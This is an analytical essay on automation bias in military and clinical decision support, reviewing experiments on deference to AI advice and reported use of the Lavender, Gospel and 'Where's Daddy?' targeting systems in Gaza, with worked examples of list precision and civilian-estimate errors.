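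The true number could be higher or lower, because practice scores are only a guide to performance under time pressure. But the table does not support the conclusion that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, and it does not establish that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. If the cadets started with the right answer more often, more of their supposed rejections were cases where they already agreed with the advice, and they may have been better than the civilians at accepting a correction. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

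### What the experiment can say about combat

The cadets' lower error rate is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on high-stakes decisions may be responsible, while acknowledging that they cannot prove it. In their analysis, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The difference between cadets and civilians remained after they controlled for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

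The difference between the cadets and the civilians could have other explanations. The cadets attended a selective academy and volunteered for the survey. They were American, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the analysis did not adjust for nationality. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before AI chatbots came into general use. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's wings and tail does not depend on the state of technology, and that most people still know little about AI. Even if the task had not changed, respondents could well have understood "AI algorithm" differently in 2022 and 2025.

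Nobody was in danger, and the cadets earned credit for finishing, whether or not they answered correctly. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that low stakes can exaggerate automation bias. Among the studies it covers, those that reported the bias often used online workers paid to finish tasks quickly, while studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. Officers responsible for a real strike might therefore check more carefully than volunteers do, but they might check less carefully if they are exhausted, under fire, or working for a commander who wants a quick answer.

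The procedure may have reduced deference, because every participant had to answer before seeing the advice. Researchers use this method, among others, to make people think for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on automation bias to AI systems, cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. In the fictional case of Christo, by contrast, the analyst sees the score first.

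The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct an answer. Such errors were the clearest result in Skitka's 1999 experiment.

In the easier rounds, participants could also check the answer more easily than people can in targeting, because identifying features such as wing shape were visible on the screen. An analyst deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group has no such visible feature to check and may depend on the same phone records that the software used. The harder rounds, in which participants could not fully verify the advice, are closer to that situation, but Kahn and colleagues had to leave them out of the error analysis because nobody could reliably tell a mistake from a reasonable guess.

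Finally, they reported these error rates only for AI advice. A cadet who accepted a wrong answer from an algorithm might have accepted it as readily from an analyst, and the similar switching rates for the two advisers make this plausible. If so, removing the software would not remove the problem, although software can give wrong advice to far more people, and far faster, than any analyst.

### What serving personnel and senior officers trust

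*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports experiments in Israel that came closer to real targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, researchers built a close replica of a targeting system in use and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They compared strike decisions based on information from the system with those based on information from human analysts.

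Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, summarises the research in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if they expected heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

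This is a problem for critics who assume that military staff will defer to a machine because it seems objective. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the assumption without testing it, but warns against relying too much on a single study. In the reported results, participants were less willing to act on machine advice than on human advice, but the results do not show how often they would have noticed that the system had picked the wrong man. Someone who is suspicious of software in general can still approve a particular mistake, especially when the supporting details look convincing.

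Senior American officers' trust in AI is also conditional. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They rated their trust in a new AI technology used by the US Army in an imagined large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths, to estimate how each affected trust.

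On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence or protected forces than when it carried out strikes, and more when people kept some control and when international rules governed its use. They did not trust machines blindly, but they were judging hypothetical systems. An officer who has learned in the classroom that AI needs human oversight may still, at the end of a long shift, approve a recommendation without checking it. Trust that depends on human control is also justified only if people exercise it well, and automation bias would weaken that control.

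### Training, experience and stated limits

Doctors have taken part in more rigorous tests of training than soldiers have, including randomised trials. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

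The course evidently did not make the physicians immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also included no physicians working without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulation in which wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below an unaided baseline.

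Long experience only partly protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The radiologists were doing something close to their normal work, so expertise and a realistic task do not always keep the bias small.

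Telling people about an aid's limits can help, at least if the warning is specific to the case at hand. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again received deliberately wrong advice on three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

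The trial tested the two measures together, so its results do not show which one worked. A general accuracy figure indicates how often to expect an error but not where to look for it. The coloured light may have helped more because it directed users' attention to particular cases. But the light was also an automated judgement, and in a targeting system, several models trained on the same faulty records could all show green for the wrong person.

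BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not reduce automation bias. If the same holds in a command post, a rule that a human remains accountable for every strike would establish who is to blame but would not make anyone more likely to spot an error.

### Checks and interface design

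A more direct method is to make people consult evidence other than the recommendation. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that the most promising approach is to get users to engage with the evidence, because working harder to verify advice makes them less complacent when it is wrong. For a targeting staff, this could mean that an analyst records an assessment before seeing the score, or that a second analyst works from a different source.

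Interface design can also discourage checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake if this took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. An interface that lets staff accept a target with one click but makes them justify a rejection in writing would therefore push them towards approval. Requiring the same work for either answer would at least remove that incentive.

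In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, showing ratings on several factors instead of one overall score also helped. An analyst who saw the parts of Christo's score could at least ask whether each had an innocent explanation.

An aid can improve accuracy overall even if it causes some automation bias. In a test reported by BrainFacts, 40 clinicians examined knee scans, and their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent when they used AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

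Individual staff cannot fix every cause of over-reliance. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the army's handling of Patriot with the navy's handling of Aegis, and argues that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the use of a system. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote them are responsible. Even a careful cadet who joins such a unit will have to follow those procedures.

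### When explanations make reliance worse

Many proposals for safer systems would have the software explain its recommendations, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance and some in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. An outline drawn around the suspicious part of an aircraft's wing makes checking easier because the user can look at the wing, but a list of reasons for suspecting a man does not help with checking if the user has no way to verify those reasons.

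Romeo and Conti found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without improving their decisions. Both very technical and very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. A junior analyst who had just finished a short course would fit that description.

This complicates the Israeli result. The researchers present explanations as a remedy for algorithm aversion, and the abstract reports that they led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully. Participants also became as willing to act on the machine's information as on a human analyst's. That is an improvement if the recommendations are reliable, but if the system is often wrong, the explanations could remove a hesitation that was protecting people.

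In Christo's case, the software could truthfully list his phone calls and his trips near the base, and the list would make the score look well founded. The analyst would need information missing from that explanation to find out whether he was only delivering bread.

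## The simulated drone strike experiment with random machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants decided whether a simulated drone should fire a missile. A robot gave them advice that was right only half the time, and they had no way to check it. When the advice contradicted their first judgement, participants changed their minds in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second.

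The experiment is strong evidence that people who are unsure will defer to a machine. Participants deferred more often when the advice was to spare a target than when it was to strike, so the experiment is not evidence that machine advice makes people more willing to kill.

### Eight photographs in five seconds

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates, and the second online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. The researchers first showed all participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They asked participants to take the task as seriously as possible and told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

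In each of 12 rounds, the participant sees eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carry a tick, which marks enemies, and four carry a tilde (~), which marks civilians. One photograph then reappears without its symbol. The participant has to remember which symbol it carried and rate her confidence from 0 to 100.

The robot then gives its own answer. When it introduced itself, it said that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was hers. It actually processed no images. The researchers had programmed it to agree with the participant in half the rounds and disagree in the other half, regardless of the correct answer. She answers again, gives a new confidence rating and, after a further comment from the robot, chooses to fire or withdraw. Participants did not learn during the task whether any of their choices were right.

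### Two-thirds of decisions, not of people

*Study* (2024), UC Merced's news release, opens by saying that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. The paper's figures are percentages of decisions, not of people. Each participant faced six disagreements, so an average of two-thirds could mean that everyone gave way four times, or that two-thirds of participants always gave way and the rest never did. The share who changed their minds at least once could be far higher than two-thirds. If each disagreement had an independent two-in-three chance of a reversal, that share would be over 99 per cent. The release later says, correctly, that subjects changed their minds about two-thirds of the time.

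The final decisions about the missile followed a similar pattern. When the robot had disagreed, participants acted against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second.

Participants deferred more in the drone task than in the aircraft identification experiment, but not three times as much. In the aircraft experiment they switched in 23 per cent of rounds with advice, which is not directly comparable with these rates because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them and they had no reason to switch. Counting all rounds with advice, participants in the drone task switched in about 30 per cent of rounds in the laboratory and 35 per cent online.

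When the robot agreed with them, participants almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments. The robot agreed at random, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right, and more than a quarter of the answers it agreed with were wrong. Participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed lost 8 to 9 points of confidence. They had started out more confident, at about 66 points, compared with 49 or 50 for those who changed their answer. In the laboratory, participants who reversed their answer ended up no more confident than before, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced by it.

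### What random advice does to accuracy

Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70 per cent of the time and the robot's answer is right half the time, independently of hers. The robot then contradicts her when she is right in 35 per cent of rounds and when she is wrong in 15 per cent. If she reverses a share *r* of her answers when contradicted, her final accuracy is 0.7 − 0.35*r* + 0.15*r*, or 0.7 − 0.2*r*. At a reversal rate of two-thirds, it falls to about 57 per cent. The lowest it can fall is 50 per cent, if she copies the robot every time.

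UC Merced reports a larger drop, from about 70 per cent to about 50, because the paper gives final accuracy only for rounds in which the robot disagreed. For those rounds the formula becomes 0.7 − 0.4*r*, since the loss is no longer averaged with rounds in which the robot agreed and nothing changed. The third row below shows the same calculation with each experiment's own numbers.

| Rounds in which the robot disagreed | Laboratory | Online |
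|---|---|---|
| First answers correct (rate for all rounds) | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Expected final accuracy if right and wrong answers are equally likely to be reversed | 46.3% | 44.8% |
| Reported final accuracy | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants in the laboratory did better than the calculation predicts because they had some sense of when their memory had failed them. The published figures imply that, when the machine disagreed, they reversed about 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones.

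The online figures are harder to explain. Holbrook and colleagues report that these participants, too, were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. Final accuracy should therefore be above 44.8 per cent, but they report 41.3. The figures would be consistent only if at least 75 per cent of first answers in the disputed rounds had been right, which is unlikely because the robot disagreed regardless of whether an answer was right. One of the published percentages may be wrong or may refer to a different set of rounds. Either way, accuracy in disputed rounds fell by roughly 20 points.

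Across all rounds, the loss of accuracy was about half that. Assuming accuracy hardly changed when the robot agreed, it fell overall from 72 to about 63 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to about 53 per cent online.

If the adviser is right with probability *q* instead of one half, final accuracy is 0.7 + *r*(*q* − 0.7), so deference lowers accuracy only when *q* is below 0.7. With a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same two-thirds reversal rate would have raised accuracy to 83 per cent. The participants' deference reduced their accuracy because the robot was worse at the task than they were. The formula assumes that the person and the machine make mistakes independently, which would not be true if both relied on the same faulty records.

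### The robot's body

In the laboratory, some participants sat near a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, with moving arms and facial expressions, while others saw the same figure projected at life size. This made no detectable difference to their decisions, although the researchers had expected the physical robot to be more persuasive.

The online experiment divided people equally among three versions of the machine adviser. Participants reversed 67.9 per cent of disputed identifications with the animated humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a box-like device that spoke in the same way, and 65.1 per cent when the same device answered in a text box. The text result matters most for targeting software, which usually has no face or social manner, and it was only slightly below the result for the humanoid.

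Participants' opinions of the robot made more difference, and those who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Online participants also rated the robots' ability at the task above their own (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale).

### Deference and readiness to strike

A person who always copies a machine will fire more or less often depending on how often it recommends a strike. To show that machine advice lowers the threshold for force, an experiment would therefore have to find that people follow recommendations to strike more readily than recommendations to hold fire, or that they fire more often overall.

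Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. In both experiments, participants who first identified enemies were more likely to reverse their answer than those who first identified civilians. For the decision to fire or withdraw, the odds of a reversal were a little over twice as high after an initial "enemy" answer. Reluctance to fire may explain part of this difference, because participants who still thought the target hostile but withdrew also counted as reversing. The asymmetry was smaller for identifications alone. The finding fits the Israeli experiments that Shereshevsky describes, in which military personnel hesitated most over machine information when they expected heavy collateral damage.

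Random advice can lead crews to kill more civilians even if they give way more often when a robot answers "civilian" than when it answers "enemy". Suppose a crew sees 200 enemies and 200 civilians and identifies 70 per cent of each correctly. Without advice, it strikes 140 enemies and 60 civilians. If a robot disputes half of its answers at random, and the crew gives way 70 per cent of the time when the robot's answer is "civilian" and 50 per cent when it is "enemy", the crew strikes 106 enemies and 74 civilians, which is 20 fewer targets overall but 14 more civilians.

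The robot in the experiment also recommended sparing as often as striking, whereas software that only nominates targets never recommends sparing. An analyst who defers to such software can only be swayed towards approving strikes, even if she would have accepted advice to hold fire more readily. Strikes can then increase without any change in her attitude to killing.

### Whether the participants were foolish to give way

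The paper's title uses "overtrust" to describe the participants' behaviour relative to the robot's true accuracy, which they did not know. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time should switch when the two disagree, because on those figures the robot's answer has a 63 per cent chance of being correct. Her mistake is believing the robot is that accurate, with little basis beyond its description of itself.

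She had little chance to correct it in twelve rounds. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. But she should expect four or five disagreements even with a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time, and she got six. Without feedback, she could hardly have told such a robot from one giving random advice.

Looking harder would not have helped her either, because the symbols had nothing to do with the buildings beneath them. Once the symbols had gone from the screen, no skill or local knowledge could help her work out the answer. Intelligence analysts can often replay a video, ask a colleague or wait for another source, though the analyst in Christo's case could not check the translation.

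The researchers write that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for tests with military and police personnel. Their participants were civilians with no commander, legal adviser or rules of engagement, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Like Skitka's 1999 experiment, the drone experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison.

### Feedback, speed and visible evidence

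Later experiments have changed the conditions that made the drone task so hard for participants. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the model 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. Participants without feedback had learned nothing useful about the model, even though it had argued against answers they were very confident in.

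Feedback only partly solved the problem. In the first of the four experiments, an adviser that participants had already seen make four mistakes still persuaded them 61 per cent of the time when they were very unsure of the answer. The task was not military, but targeting staff who never learn whom a strike killed also lack feedback.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to drone work in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*. Seventeen people wearing virtual reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone and had about two seconds to mark each object as a target or not. A coloured frame showed the AI's verdict. Participants were correct 87 to 90 per cent of the time when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong their accuracy fell to 50 per cent with a fast system and 61 per cent with a slower one. The slower system was also described as more accurate, so delay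 may not explain the whole difference. The sample is also very small.

The same researchers simulated teams by combining individual answers. Teams of eight recovered to 100 per cent accuracy after the slower system's wrong verdicts, but reached only 74 per cent after the fast system's, because members tended to make the same mistakes. Adding reviewers to a strike decision may therefore achieve little if they all see the machine's answer before forming a view.

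Holbrook's laboratory has since studied simulated emergencies. UC Merced's profile of the laboratory, *How I AI*, describes virtual fires and shootings in which robots led people past clearly marked exits, and one study in which over half of participants delayed evacuation because a robot told them to stay. These results extend the finding to a setting where people could see evidence against the advice, but not to decisions about killing. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) draws on the same research programme to argue that AI systems should estimate and counteract their users' overtrust. A system could do so reliably only if it could estimate well when it was likely to be wrong.

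People may also trust a machine more to identify what is in an image than to make moral judgments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, several participants doubted that a computer program could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These comments are weak evidence of how they behaved, because people who defer to advice can usually find their own reasons for the decision. Still, remembering a symbol is a different task from weighing lives, and people who defer to a machine on the first may not do so on the second.

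An Australian study provides the clearest contrast with the drone task. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched filmed encounters and decided whether to shoot an approaching stranger. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect, but the results showed nothing like the reversals in the drone experiments.

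The cadets may have been indifferent to the labels because they could see the stranger throughout and judge for themselves what he was carrying. This is a more likely reason than the researchers' warning that labels could be wrong, since Holbrook's robot also admitted that it was fallible and people followed it anyway. Even so, in one set of clips the cadets decided correctly much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, which means that they shot people they should have spared. Some of those clips carried a correct label, but it did not measurably reduce the mistakes.

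## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" are software systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to find targets in Gaza after Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel suggested buildings and other structures to attack, Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a suspect had gone home. Most public information about Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the military denies much of it.

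The best-supported of the serious allegations is that Israeli commanders, on the first day of the war, raised the number of civilians whom officers could put at risk in a strike. This had little to do with software, and it happened about two weeks before the army, according to the officers, let staff adopt Lavender's lists without reviewing them. But the software may have mattered a great deal, because it supplied many more targets to which the looser rules could apply.

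### Three systems

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to check for links to an armed group. The military first used it in an operation in 2021. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reports that the algorithms searched intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks and produced the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. If an analyst accepted a recommendation, a senior officer placed it in the "target bank", a stock of targets for later attack. A former military leader told the Washington Post that the software could do a week's work in 30 minutes, for example by finding tiny changes in years of satellite footage that suggested a buried rocket launcher.

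*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, made the Lavender system public. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious traits include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

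The officers described "Where's Daddy?" as one of several programs that tracked thousands of people at once. When a person on its list entered his family home, it alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing.

### From a list of names to a strike

According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and confirm that he was there. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign off on it.

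After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing eligible for such a strike, whatever his rank, but Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who many of them were. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

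The officers said that the only remaining identity check for suspected junior members was to make sure the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a software error. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, sometimes just long enough to hear a male voice, and checked dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

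Officers then copied names into the tracking programs. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior members, to save more expensive munitions, and that these bombs often destroyed the whole house.

Some strikes missed their target. In the full article, reposted by Transcend, one officer recalls that a man was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. The officers also said the army had stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects, so it would often not have learned whether Lavender had been right about them.

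B. said that, at its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. This figure does not measure how many people were attacked.

### Testimony and denials

The IDF and the officers agree that the tools exist and that analysts use them to look for targets, but they disagree about almost everything that would show how much the human decision mattered.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Israeli military's position |
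|---|---|---|
| Lavender rated residents as likely militants | Abraham's sources; a 2023 lecture by an Israeli officer describes a similar system | Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's sources | No list of people approved for attack exists |
| About 10 per cent were errors | Abraham's sources, citing an internal sample | Staff regularly update the database and verify its data |
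| Staff checked only that a junior suspect was male | Several of Abraham's sources; one gave the figure of 20 seconds | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| The army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths per junior suspect | Two of Abraham's sources; the New York Times reports an order with a limit of 20 | Rules changed after 7 October, but officers assess each strike individually |

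In part of its denial, the IDF rejects reports that AI autonomously selects targets, which the officers did not claim. They described people who approved the software's choices with hardly any scrutiny. The IDF also says its rules require an analyst to examine the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike. Written rules are weak evidence of what staff did in October 2023. But the officers said that the army had authorised the shortcut, not that they had broken the rules, so the two accounts conflict directly over what the army allowed.

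In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the military's data science and AI centre. He described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff ranked the results and set the threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The army had used this system in 2021, and it may have differed from Lavender as the officers knew it, but the lecture is good evidence that the military had built software of this kind.

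The other claims are harder to check. The Guardian published a matching account in April 2024, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the second story is not independent corroboration. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the systems seem to have been used more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise warn that outsiders can rarely determine what role such software played in a particular strike.

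### The 20-second check

Kahn and colleagues think the early account of checks lasting seconds was probably wrong. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports an argument by two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that would support this view. They describe the software's output as a "very preliminary" part of the process, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". If they are right, B. may have mistaken one short step for the whole review.

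B.'s account partly allows for this, since he said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. But that examination would not have corrected a mistaken identity, because it is about how many bystanders a strike may kill, on the assumption that the man in the house is a militant. A later review would protect a wrongly listed man only if someone in the target room checked again who he was, using evidence other than his score. Abraham's sources said that nobody did this for junior suspects.

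The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, although several described the check on the target's sex. Later writers have sometimes omitted that the figure has a single source. *Data, Decisions, and Death*, a 2026 essay from the Arab Reform Initiative, presents 20 seconds as the time the Israeli army spends approving automated targets.

The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. They date the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, and one said that the tracking programs did not include everyone on the lists until a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. But another, E., said that the army mass-bombed junior militants only in the first week or two. If E. is right, the army was winding down these strikes at about the time it approved the automatic use of Lavender, and the number of deaths caused by unchecked scores could be much smaller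 than one might infer from the 37,000 names. The number could be very large if the others are right, and only strike records could settle the question.

### The limit on civilian deaths

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed a fixed number of civilians to be killed along with each junior suspect. One said the number was 15 and the other said 20. B. said that it fell to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because families were often at home, and that commanders then raised it again. On several occasions, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in an attack on a battalion or brigade commander.

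The New York Times later confirmed the central point from a much larger set of interviews, with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Kingsley (2024) and colleagues reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. According to Country News's account of the investigation, more than 25 of those interviewed had helped to select or vet targets, and the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but maintained that its forces had kept to the law.

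The order allowed the military to attack fighters at home with their families. According to The Jerusalem Post, it had previously struck them only when they were alone outside, and officers had to know that no civilian would be harmed. The Arab Reform Initiative instead gives the earlier limit as ten civilian deaths. The change was large on either account. Abraham quotes an American general who helped direct the campaign against Islamic State as saying that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

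An officer allowed to approve attacks expected to kill up to 20 people could still weigh each one, as the law requires and as the IDF says its officers do, and refuse most of them. The limit did not make 20 deaths proportionate in every case. Abraham's source A., who served in a target operations room, said that in practice nobody weighed anything and that the principle of proportionality "did not exist". The Times investigation is better evidence that the higher limit existed than that officers used it this way. The results were severe in any case. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* gives the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

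The officers said that a program also estimated how many people were in a house, by taking the pre-war number of residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. In earlier wars, staff had watched the house instead. Human Rights Watch (2024) questions whether the phone-tower data the military used to monitor evacuation were accurate enough to inform military decisions.

Even perfect data on a neighbourhood would not have made the method safe. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each and half of the people have left. The program estimates five people per house, which is the correct average. But families tend to leave together, so five houses may be empty and five full, which makes the estimate wrong for every house. With a limit of five civilian deaths, officers could bomb any of the ten, although half of them contain twice as many people as the rule permits. Displaced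 relatives sheltering in a house make the undercount worse, and one officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. An automated estimate can therefore raise the number of deaths that a force accepts without anyone changing the limit.

### A hypothetical list of suspects

The reported error rate of 10 per cent is easy to misunderstand because a classifier's accuracy can mean several things. The numbers in the following example are invented and do not describe Lavender.

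A territory has 1.1 million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants. Software flags 90 per cent of the militants, or 27,000 people. It also flags a small share of the other 1,070,000 adults. This share, the false positive rate, largely determines the list's precision, which is the share of people on it who are militants.

| False positive rate | Militants flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
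| 1% | 27,000 | 10,700 | 72% |
| 5% | 27,000 | 53,500 | 34% |

In the first row, the software correctly classifies 99 of every 100 civilians, yet more than a quarter of the people on its list are civilians. As with Patriot's false alarms, this is due to the imbalance in numbers: civilians outnumber militants by about 36 to one. The total of 37,700 is close to the figure B. gave for Lavender only by coincidence.

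Lowering the cut-off makes the list much worse than the overall figures suggest. Suppose staff want more targets and accept a lower score. The software now finds 95 per cent of the militants, but its false positive rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The list gains 1,500 militants and 42,800 civilians, so only about one in 30 of the new names belongs to a militant. An officer who remembers how well the original list performed will trust the new names far too much.

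The army's sample, as the officers described it, came from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90 per cent measured precision. To reach that figure in the example, the software could wrongly flag no more than about three civilians in 1,000. That is possible, but the figure would hold only for the cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample, and B. said that the cut-off kept changing. At times it was low enough to include police officers and civil defence workers. A sample of 300 would also leave a margin of error of about three percentage points.

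The sample may also have missed the mistake that B. called the most common. It measured whether the person on the list was affiliated with Hamas, but the army found him through his phone, and a militant might have given the phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A correct score would then lead the air force to the wrong man's house. Affiliation with Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

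### What a short check can remove

Checking that the target is a man removes only women from the list, so it does not protect men flagged by mistake, such as a baker, a policeman or a militant's brother. In the example with a 1 per cent false positive rate, if half of the 10,700 wrongly flagged civilians were women, the check would raise precision from 72 to about 83 per cent. But software trained on data about male militants will probably flag mostly men. If nine in ten of the civilians on the list are men, the check raises precision only to about 74 per cent.

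To reach 95 per cent precision without rejecting any militants, reviewers would have to find and remove about 87 per cent of the civilians. They would need information that separates a militant from someone whose phone records look like a militant's, and time to obtain it. Listening to the person's calls might help, but that depends on understanding them. The Post investigation found that the military's language software had trouble with slang, and The Jerusalem Post quotes one person's complaint that nobody monitoring a thousand conversations a day wants to hear about "every watermelon in Gaza".

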